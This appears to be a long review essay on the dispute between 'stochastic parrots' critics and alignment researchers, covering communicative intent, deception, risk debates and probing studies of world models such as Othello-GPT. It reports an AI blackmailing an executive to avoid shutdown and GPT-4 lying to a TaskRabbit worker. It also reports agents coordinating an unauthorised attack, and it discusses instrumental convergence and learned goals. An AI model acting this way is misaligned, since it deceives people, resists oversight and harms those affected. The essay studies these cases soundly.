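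John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a reason for doubt. The machine's model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, without identifying it as the system doing the predicting. The model would then include the fact that the Predict-O-Matic's announcements cause bank failures, but the machine would not use this fact to choose its own announcements.

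Demski's problem hardly arises in a language model's basic training. When a network predicts the next word of an old letter, the writer has already chosen that word, so the prediction can't change it. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for influencing anyone. The problem does arise when developers train a chatbot on people's reactions to its answers, because the answers affect those reactions.

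### Deception without intent

In the same month that the stochastic-parrots paper appeared, Kenton and colleagues (2021) published *Alignment of Language Agents*, about systems whose only actions consist of producing text. They wanted to discuss deception without first settling whether such a system has intentions, so they adapted a definition from the study of animal signals. Roughly, a sender deceives a receiver if three things are true:

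1. The receiver notices some signal from the sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender, and that would be appropriate if the signal meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Some female fireflies flash the mating signal of another species and eat the males that arrive. This is deception by the definition above, which doesn't require deciding what a firefly intends. For a chatbot trained on people's ratings, a high rating can take the place of the firefly's meal. If the chatbot falsely tells a user that it has double-checked a sum, and the reassured user gives it a high rating, it has deceived the user in this sense.

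An alignment researcher who reports that a model deceived somebody may not be contradicting the claim that models lack communicative intent. The definition of deception doesn't require the system to have a goal, because a rating can reinforce an answer that the system did not produce to get a good rating. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also covers cases that most people would call mistakes, such as a wrong answer that happens to please the user.

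*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a case that looks much more like deliberate deception. In a safety test, GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, could hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. It asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People set the overall goal, but the aim of deceiving the worker arose during the task, and the paper treats this as a limited analogue of communicative intent.

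If we take the written reasoning at face value, the lie goes further than the octopus's impersonation of B, because it works by getting the worker to recognise that somebody is telling him about an impairment, as Grice required. The case also shows how a goal can lead to a communicative intent. A chess engine can win by moving pieces, but a system that can only write to people has few ways to achieve a goal other than affecting its readers. However, the written reasoning may not reveal a real intent, since a novelist could have written the same reasoning for a scheming robot in a story.

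### A predictor and its characters

The comparison with a novelist resembles an idea that became popular among alignment researchers in 2022. Earlier writers had sorted future AI systems into three types, which Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* illustrates with climate change. An agent would try to stop global warming without further instructions. A genie would write an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, then wait for another order. An oracle would only answer the question of how best to stop global warming. *Simulators* (2022), written under the name Janus, argued that GPT is none of the three.

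Janus compares GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both a rolling rock and a tiger chasing a deer but don't share the tiger's goal. Similarly, a language model has learned a rule for continuing text, and the text may contain a swindler, a saint or a weather report. Janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. In the chess example, White and Black would be characters trying to beat each other, while the network that predicts their moves would not be trying to help either one win.

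Janus thus denies more than Bender and colleagues did, because a predictor with no goals of any kind cannot have communicative intent either. But the characters may have both. A supporter of the 2021 paper could accept that the predictor has no goals and reply that the characters exist only in the reader's mind, like the coherence of GPT-3's biography of Dmitry Utkin. To answer that, Janus would need evidence that something inside the network corresponds to a character and affects the network's output.

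The comparison with physics also has a weakness, because developers trained the network and rewarded it for good results, whereas nobody did this to the laws of physics. Hubinger and colleagues explained how training might produce goals, so whether a predictor has any depends on what training does. When developers train a chatbot to play the same helpful assistant in every conversation, its users hardly ever meet any other character. If that assistant pursues a goal, it makes little difference to them whether the goal belongs to the character or to the predictor.

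### Working out who wrote the text

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas brought the two debates together. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts with the people who write the text. In his simplified account, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms a communicative intention I that suits them, and expresses it in an utterance U. The probability of finding a particular utterance in a large collection of text is then

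p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)

where the sum covers all the combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions that a writer might have. A language model's training text contains only the utterances. But the beginning and end of a text usually come from the same writer, so a model can predict the end better if it works out something about the writer from the beginning. Andreas gives the example of a text that starts to explain the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anybody believes that they are, but to continue the text well, a model needs some idea of what else such a person would believe.

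Andreas claims that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, or of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what she says.

Andreas illustrated both with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without any information about who wrote them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. If the network had mixed statements from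 the whole encyclopedia, nearly all its articles would have drawn on both lists.

A simple classifier could also tell the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token (the unit of text the network reads) with 98% accuracy. No classifier could do much better if each token is one statement, the lists don't overlap, and the authors who believe everything use both lists equally. Such an author has a 1 in 16 chance of taking all five statements from the same list, and would then look like an A-type or B-type author. Since these authors wrote a third of the articles, even the best possible classifier would be wrong about once in 48 articles. Finally, when Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it produced was A-type.

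Andreas asks whether this network, as a whole, is an agent with communicative intent. He answers "Clearly not", because its articles don't even share one coherent view of its toy world. It can write like an A-type author without being one. Andreas therefore agrees with the 2021 denial of intent, at least for such a network, but not with Bender and Koller's claim that it is hopeless to work out from text alone what lies behind it.

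The encyclopedia is rather weak evidence against that claim. Its authors' "beliefs" are just lists of strings, so the network could identify an author without connecting any statement to the world. The network also had only three types of author to distinguish, whereas Bender and Koller stressed that people constantly form new intents.

Andreas also discusses experiments with real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas treats the attitude a reviewer wants to express as part of the reviewer's communicative intention. A sceptic could say that the unit only tracks whether the wording is favourable,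 which is a property of the text.

Another experiment concerned goals and used questions, collected by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt said that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. Andreas concludes that the model could imitate authors with different aims. With the Professor Smith prompt, it still got 42% of the questions wrong, so it either imitated him imperfectly or did not know the answers.

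His opening examples are more entertaining but prove less. In one, Syd has eaten Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. This is a sensible plan to deceive Lou without telling him anything, like leaving B's handkerchief at the scene of the murder. But the text came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so it doesn't show what a model can learn from prediction alone.

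Andreas also gives a reason to doubt that these models plan much. Standard planning methods often explore many branching possibilities for as long as needed. A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is generally too little to reproduce such a search. It can, however, write out intermediate steps and continue from them, as GPT-4 did in the TaskRabbit case. The fixed computation per token also counts against the idea of a learned optimizer inside a language model, although a limited search might still fit.

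He denies that a model is an agent because it is inconsistent from one text to the next, but this reason applies less well to a chatbot that developers have trained to play the same character every time. Even a consistent system, though, might represent an intention without having one. A swindler writing to a widow chooses his words for their effect on her, while a predictor could write the same words because letters like his tend to continue that way. If the widow became suspicious, the swindler would change his approach, and a good predictor of swindlers would change it too. The letters alone may therefore never show whether anything in the system is trying to get her money, and researchers would have to examine what happens inside the network to find out.

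### Who denied what

Few of these writers have said what would change their minds, so most of the last column is an inference from their reasons.

| Who | What they denied | On what ground | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A system trained only on text can learn meaning | Text alone carries too little information about what people intend | Proof that a text-only system had connected words to things, or perhaps accurate translation learned without paired sentences |
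| Bender and colleagues | A language model's text rests on communicative intent | Training never included sharing thoughts with a listener | A system that was itself accountable for the truth of what it wrote |
| Bender, in the 2024 lectures | Computers have more than a limited capacity for communicative intent | Their aims are pre-programmed, or have too little to do with what their words mean | A system whose aims fitted the meaning of its words across open-ended conversation |
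| Hubinger and colleagues | A system that does well in training must have the goal its developers trained it for | Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training | A reliable way to read a system's goal from its insides, or to guarantee it through training |
| Kenton and colleagues | Deception requires intent | Animals can deceive in a sense that leaves intent out | Evidence that the definition cannot usefully separate deception from error |
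| Janus | The predictor itself has goals | The same rule continues texts about characters with opposite goals, or with none | The same aim turning up in the output whichever character the prompt called for |
| Andreas | A language model as a whole is an agent with communicative intent | It does not keep to coherent beliefs from one text to the next | A model that kept the same beliefs and intentions across all its texts |

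## Why did the two groups disagree about the danger?

Text from a language model can do harm by misleading a reader or by triggering an action, as when a bank's computer carries out a payment order. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors worried mostly about misled readers, while alignment researchers worried more about what a capable system might do. The alignment researchers' argument holds even if nobody reads the system's output.

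### How missing intent leads to harm

Bender and colleagues trace much of the harm to readers' habit of imagining that somebody meant the text and will take responsibility for it. Readers then give a biased or false sentence more weight than they should, and there may be nobody to hold responsible when it does damage.

Some of this bias is easy to overlook. The phrase "women doctors" suggests that a doctor is a man unless somebody says otherwise. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" treats her as a child and the sexism as normal. A model trained on such language will reproduce it and may amplify it. The model's output can hurt readers who belong to the group it describes. It can also teach other readers a stereotype or confirm one they already hold, which makes them more likely to discriminate. Some of the output may also end up in the training data of later models.

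The paper's example of deliberate misuse comes from the study by McGuffie and Newhouse that is also the source of the Dmitry Utkin biography. They showed that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could easily fill a recruitment message board with such posts, and a newcomer would feel surrounded by people who agreed with him. This would harm the recruits, and probably do worse harm to anyone they went on to attack.

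Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation system rendered his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues fear that such errors could be even harder to spot in longer passages of fluent text, because nothing in the text would look odd.

Missing intent plays a different part in each of these cases. The man on Facebook did intend something, but the police misunderstood it. The extremists also have a purpose, but the crowd that seems to be posting on their message board doesn't exist. A slur hurts its target whether or not anyone meant it. In the arrest and on the message board, the harm comes from a reader who is mistaken about the person or people behind the text. This danger would remain even if language models had intentions, because the recruit would still overestimate how many people he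 had met.

Some of the risks the paper describes don't involve such a reader. If a company uses a language model to sort job applications, bias in the model can keep someone from getting a job even if nobody reads the model's text. A model can also leak personal information from its training data, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this risk doesn't depend on how coherent its text seems.

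### How a capable system leads to harm

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, explained the alignment argument to his own field, which he said had little contact with the people working on long-term risk. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes several ways a highly capable system could become dangerous.

The developers may choose a bad objective. A measure that works well in familiar situations can stop working once a system optimizes strongly for it. A system rewarded for reducing complaints might improve the service, or it might hide the complaint form. Even if the objective is good, the system may learn a slightly different one in training, which is the worry about learned optimizers.

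Whatever its objective, a capable system will usually do better at it with more money, computing power or influence. It therefore has a reason to acquire them, even if its instructions don't mention them. Alignment researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Bowman notes that this applies even to a system that deals with people only through text. He adds that developers may not notice the problem, since they cannot directly read a neural network's workings, and that people will want to use a helpful system before anyone has shown it is safe.

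The argument that these systems are dangerous requires them to be competent, but not to mean anything. A program that changes a password can lock its operators out even if the new password is gibberish. But a system that combined words haphazardly would hardly ever manage to lock anyone out. So the two groups disagree about the danger mainly because they disagree about whether such systems can reliably produce particular results. Bowman considers none of the arguments for catastrophe conclusive, though he knows of no simple refutation of any of them.

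He also lists a danger that could arise even if AI systems followed their instructions. The organisations that first build highly capable AI might become so rich, and so independent of other people's labour, that nobody could hold them to account. Bender and her co-authors have long worried about unaccountable companies, so the two groups share much the same concern here.

### A list that both groups could use

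*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper cites the stochastic-parrots paper alongside the paper on deception by Zac Kenton and colleagues. Kenton was also a member of Weidinger and Mellor's team.

Much of the list also appears in the stochastic-parrots paper, including stereotypes, leaks of private information, the electricity models use and the tendency to treat a chatbot as a person. Weidinger and colleagues warn that if people think a chatbot has intentions of its own, they may blame it for its output and overlook the company that built it. They also cite a 2012 finding that people respond more socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it isn't human. If that is right, telling users they are talking to a machine will help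 less than one might hope.

Other entries are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Weidinger and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which two programs negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could likewise learn to manipulate its users.

The list by Weidinger and colleagues also marks each risk as observed or anticipated. Stereotyping had already been observed. In one set of tests, GPT-3 completed an analogy about "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. The anticipated risks included excessive trust in human-like chatbots and help with writing code for cyber attacks.

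The overlap is large partly because Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on abilities several years away and risks from *superintelligence*, meaning a system far more intelligent than people. Those exclusions removed most of what the two groups disagree about. But 21 risks remained, and a researcher could work on them without first deciding whether a language model understands anything.

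### Claiming too little and claiming too much

Bowman complained mainly that language researchers had begun to understate what their systems could do, often in reaction to hype. He called this *underclaiming* and gave several examples.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading comprehension test in ways that fooled programs but not people. On one version, the best program they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing trained language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half examined only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of a similar design scored 96%.

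Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's central claim under some definitions of meaning, but objects to researchers who cite it as if it showed that language models perform badly.

Bowman also criticises some of the evidence in the stochastic-parrots paper. Bender and colleagues had cited low scores on tests from which researchers had removed accidental cues. He says one of the methods uses weak models to help choose which questions to remove, which can distort other models' scores by an unknown amount. In the extreme case, a test made up only of questions that a particular model gets wrong would give that model a score of zero, however good it was.

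Bowman thinks underclaiming causes harm in two ways. Suppose researchers tell a company that its program for screening job applicants doesn't understand language. The company can see that the program is useful, so it stops listening to the researchers and ignores their accurate warning that the program discriminates. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, since few people will plan for something that experts call impossible.

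Bowman documents the misleading claims well, but he gives no example of a company that ignored a warning because of them or of a danger that caught people unprepared. Whether underclaiming hampers preparation seems to depend on the danger. Bender and colleagues denied that language models understand anything and still warned about fake recruits on message boards. That kind of harm requires only fluent text, and they never denied that the text was fluent. An attack on a computer network also requires competence. Anyone who took "haphazardly stitching together" as a forecast would have had little reason to worry about Weidinger and colleagues' entry on cyber attacks. So Bowman is probably right about dangers that grow as systems get better at their tasks, which he says concern him most.

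Bowman agrees that the opposite mistake, hype, is also harmful, and gives the example of a 2018 paper which claimed that a program translated as well as people do. Bender and Inie argue that human-like descriptions make people trust systems that are likely to fail. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers misled themselves by naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could then be convinced that it understood something. Bender and Inie would also rather say what a system is "good for" than what it is "good at", because they see it as a tool with uses, not a person with skills.

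McDermott's advice helps prevent both mistakes, because a neutral name leaves open what the program can do until somebody has tested it. Bender and Inie prefer to describe what people use a system for, which is less neutral in practice. A security team needs to know how good a system is at finding weaknesses in software, even if nobody intended it for that use, and such a description may leave that out.

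### The pause letter

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited the stochastic-parrots paper in support.

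The researchers who wrote the paper did not welcome this. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Three days after the letter, they published a joint reply on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought that its talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that such language shifts blame away from the people who build the systems: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

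The reply is persuasive about what the letter left out, but less persuasive as an answer to the worry the letter raised, because a company can be fully accountable for a machine it doesn't know how to control. Writing later about the exchange, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" as overlapping communities, and note that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from people who were also trying to reduce the risks of AI.

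### Do doom and utopia share a premise?

Bender and Hanna developed the criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that AI is a con that enriches a few people and that there is no reason to expect it to cause an apocalypse. Bender told El País that people who predict catastrophe and people who promise utopia both say AI is here and inevitable, and differ only about the ending. She told El Español that both groups assume somebody has built an all-powerful machine or is about to, and that the warnings help to sell the product. She wants laws that regulate what companies do in areas such as privacy, fraud and cybercrime, not laws aimed at a "magic" thinking machine.

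Both stories assume that very powerful systems are possible and may come soon, but they need not both assume that such systems are inevitable. Asking for a pause makes sense only if development can be stopped, although the DAIR reply did find passages in the letter about adapting to the disruption that AI would cause. The shared premise could be true even though companies profit from it, just as an arms manufacturer's missiles may work even though it gains when people fear them.

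Safety researchers have found this treatment puzzling. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* imagines future historians trying to understand why the ethics researchers thought the safety researchers were the same as the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. In its account, the accelerationists thought the safety researchers were the same as the ethics researchers, and the safety researchers wanted to be friends with both. In the El País interview, Hanna gave one reason why the ethics researchers have been unenthusiastic about this friendship. She said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of catastrophe, had called their concerns less important because they affect fewer people, and she pointed out that those people are mostly poor or Black.

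In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), David Manheim answers for the alignment side by dividing the stochastic-parrot criticism into seven claims. One is that language models have no real goals, which he thinks recent evidence has badly weakened. Another is that they cannot be accountable and so cannot take part in giving reasons. He thinks engineering cannot refute this claim because society decides whom to hold accountable. He complains that critics who lose the argument about one claim can move to another without admitting it. The complaint is fair when someone uses the accountability claim to dismiss a danger, because a system that nobody can hold to account may still be very capable.

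Manheim also notes that the views of the paper's co-authors have diverged. In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues argued on safety grounds against building autonomous agents, systems that act with little human oversight. In a 2024 article with Émile Torres, Gebru criticised attempts to build general-purpose AI. Manheim reads both Mitchell and Gebru as taking the systems' potential more seriously than Bender does, though he is cautious about inferring their views from loosely related work.

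### Chatbots and agents

By 2026 the argument had largely turned to agents. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel that spring on the existential threat from AI, and Bender and Hanna (2026) responded to clips from it in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast. One panellist, David Krueger, said that when people talk about losing control over AI, "we're not talking about the chatbots", meaning that the concern was autonomous agents.

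Bender replied that an agent is a machine for producing synthetic text that somebody has connected to other software, "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna said the danger comes from those connections and from how much control people give up, and that Krueger's focus on autonomy distracts from the officials and companies who make those decisions.

Bender's description accepts that a system's output can cause things to happen without a human reader, so her disagreement with Krueger is about whether the system's actions are "random". A machine that took random actions could still do damage, as a toddler could in the cab of a crane, but it wouldn't carry out a plan with many steps. Hanna is right that people decide which software to connect, but they need some idea of what the system will do with the access, and it will do very different things if its actions are organised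 to achieve something.

They had a similar exchange about an experiment that the physicist Max Tegmark described on the panel. In his account, an AI system learned that an executive was going to shut it down, found evidence of his affair in the company's email, and threatened to tell his wife. Bender said that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had really been writing interactive fiction with their model Claude, and that the output matched the story. This is a reasonable objection to treating the threat as evidence of a wish to survive, since affairs and deadlines are common in blackmail plots. It is a weaker objection to the worry about harm, because if the system could send real email, the executive would receive the threat even if the system had produced it as fiction.

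### What has happened since

The stochastic-parrots paper led people to expect that readers would trust text that no person had written, and that some would come to harm. Bender and Inie point to many recent cases of "AI psychosis", in which people have delusions connected with their chatbot conversations, and to disastrous attempts to use chatbots for therapy. They also mention that people who often have romantic conversations with chatbots report more depression and less satisfaction with life. This doesn't show that the chatbots made them unhappy, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out such conversations.

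Weidinger and colleagues had illustrated the risk in 2021 with an invented dialogue in which an anxious user asks for help and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. The later cases came close to this. Unlike the message-board newcomer in the stochastic-parrots paper, who doesn't know that a machine wrote the posts, people who confide in a chatbot usually know what they are using. Readers can evidently know that no person wrote the text and still respond as if one had.

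People who accepted the alignment argument expected harm from what systems do, including things that nobody told them to do. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had coordinated an unauthorised attack by messaging each other. The messages had an effect because other agents acted on them, without a human reader having to supply a meaning. The attack fits the alignment account much better than the account of misled readers, and it is hard to describe as a series of random actions. It doesn't follow that the agents meant anything by their messages in Grice's sense, since ants also coordinate by leaving signals.

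Bender's demand that companies answer for their systems applies to such an attack as much as to a chatbot's bad advice. A court could make the company pay for the damage, but the company would still have to find out why its agents attacked and how to prevent another attack. Whether the agents meant what they wrote would be a small part of that investigation.

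## Do language models build models of the world?

A language model's intermediate results are numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can inspect them while the model runs. Since 2021, several groups have done this to test the claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". To have a world model in this sense, a system must internally represent the state of whatever a text describes, such as which doors in a story are open, and use that representation to produce its output. Researchers need different methods to find a representation and to show that the system uses it.

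### Reading a network and editing it

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A researcher might want to know whether those numbers record the state of a door in a story.

1. You collect many stories in which you know whether the door is open or shut.
2. You run the network on them and save its activations at some layer.
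3. You train a small separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict "open" or "shut" from the saved numbers. The network itself doesn't change.
4. You test the probe on stories it hasn't encountered.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and output "open" if the total is high enough. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

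A high score doesn't prove that the network has a model of the world. The activations carry traces of the words, so a powerful probe might compute from them that the door is shut even if the network never did. Researchers guard against this by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network, or by shuffling the labels to see whether the probe can learn those just as well. Even if the information is there, the network might not use it.

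To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*. They keep the story the same but change the activations partway through the network, so that the probe reads "shut" instead of "open", then run the remaining layers. If the network now writes that somebody has to open the door, its text depended on that information.

### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two people play on a board of 8 by 8 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Every move adds a disc and must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, you have to replay the game to work out from a list of moves who holds which square.

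In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Each game was a "sentence" in a language of 60 words, one for each square that starts empty. They didn't give the network the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it that B4 and C4 are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

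After training on the random games, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. There are far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues also checked for memorisation. They picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

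They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games. On an untrained network, it did little better than the linear probe, so its success depended on something the trained network had learned.

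For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's prediction for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored information about the original board. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. If there were seven legal moves, for example, they took the network's top seven and counted each illegal move among them, and each legal move missing from them, as an error.

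In 1,000 test cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These impossible positions are the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network predicted which moves would be legal even though it had no similar game to recall.

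The edits also showed which squares a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, changing a square usually affected the prediction of a move only if that square helped make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was imitating people who were trying to win.

### Mine and yours

The linear probe's poor performance would be surprising if the network represented the board. The nonlinear probe may have been computing part of the board state itself instead of only reading it from the network.

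Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This suits the game, because the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate, whereas one for "black", "white" and "empty" was only 75% accurate.

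Editing the board became much simpler too. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by pushing the activations in the probe's direction for "mine", which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73 for an unedited network. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, which is too simple to replay a game of Othello, so the network must have already worked out the state of the board.

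The discovery also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a representation is absent. A researcher who had stopped after the linear probes of 2022 might have reported that Othello-GPT had no simple record of the board, when it had one that people hadn't thought to look for.

### One board or many small rules?

Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board first and the legal moves afterwards. But from about the middle of the game, the correct list of moves increasingly often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and sometimes a fully correct board never appeared. Late in a game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a crude rule about empty squares and their neighbours may often be enough to find them. However, editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with 0.112 errors after the edit and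 1.988 without it. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) went further and argued that the network computes even the board state from many local rules, each covering particular squares and moves, and never learned a general procedure for flipping discs. If so, the network could still have a model of the board, since a representation produced by a clumsy method is still a representation. But the model would be harder to trust, because it could fail in positions that none of the rules covers.

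Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means relating what the networks had learned to the board without labelled examples. This resembles Søgaard's earlier proposal that a learner could match names to a map without being shown which name goes with which place, though both methods need someone to supply the board or map.

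Othello is an unusually easy world to learn from text. Every game in the data obeys the rules, so each move is in effect a true statement about the board. Writers of ordinary text make mistakes, lie and leave out what they think their readers know.

### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already looked for something similar in BART and T5, models trained on large collections of English text. They trained the models a little further on two kinds of short text. One kind described beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids. The other came from a text adventure game with rooms, chests and keys.

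Suppose a text states that a chest contains only a key, and then that you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although the text never states this. The experiments tested whether a linear probe could recover such consequences from the model's activations. For the beakers, the probe used the activations for the words that initially described a beaker to predict its contents at the end.

With T5, the probe got the contents of 75.5% of the beakers right, a modest improvement over 64.9% for an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker in a text right 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the untrained network. On the adventure game, it got 53.8% of situations completely right, compared with 11.3% for the untrained network. Most of this ability came from the original training on ordinary English. A network trained only on the beaker texts did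 no better than assuming that nothing had changed.

For the intervention, the researchers wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, but somebody drains the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They then replaced the part of the network's activations for the first text that described the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. The resulting activations combined the two stories, although neither text had said that both beakers were empty. A sensible next instruction would leave both beakers alone. T5 produced such an instruction 75.4% of the time with the combined activations, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

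T5 and BART kept a rough record of the situation and used it when generating text. The situations were very simple, and Li, Nye and Andreas point out that Bender and Koller's coconut catapult involves a much richer world. They also leave open whether the models' bad continuations came from errors in this record or from something else.

### Colours and compass points

A text-only model has no experience of colour, so colour is a good test of what a model can learn from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and two related models had similar representations for words that name similar colours. They measured the similarity of colours by their distance in a three-dimensional space, where colours that people find similar are close together.

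The two sets of similarities matched to some extent. For the 18 most common colour words, the correlation between them was at most 0.26 in BERT, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. They also trained a linear map from the words to the colour space, which explained much more of the variation for the real colours than for shuffled ones, with a difference of up to 0.76 for BERT. But a method that only counted which words occur near each colour word scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same measure.

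This is good evidence that text contains some of the structure of colour, but rather weak evidence that BERT had built a model of anything, since simple counts recovered so much of that structure. There was also no intervention to show that BERT used it. Colour words that appeared more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" didn't match the colour space any better than the others, which bears on the idea that language models learn from assertions.

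If a model has learned how directions relate to each other, a few examples might be enough to connect the words for them to positions in a grid. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The prompts contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each followed by the direction of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. A prompt might give examples of north and east, and the model then had to label a grid where the answer was south or west.

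GPT-3's training data might have included such grids from the web, so the researchers also tested it on worlds with all the directions rotated by the same angle. Rotation preserves the relations between directions, so someone lost in a wood who thinks east is north will also think south is east. A model that relied on these relations would do equally well in the rotated worlds, whereas one that had memorised the usual layout would fail. In a third version, the researchers assigned the directions at random, which destroyed the relations.

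GPT-3 named unseen directions correctly 30% of the time in the normal world, 29% in the turned worlds and 8% in the random one. Guessing among the eight directions would be right about 13% of the time. The largest GPT-2 model scored 13%, 14% and 10%, about the same as guessing. With colours, which the researchers represented by numerical codes, GPT-3 scored 23%, 21% and 11%.

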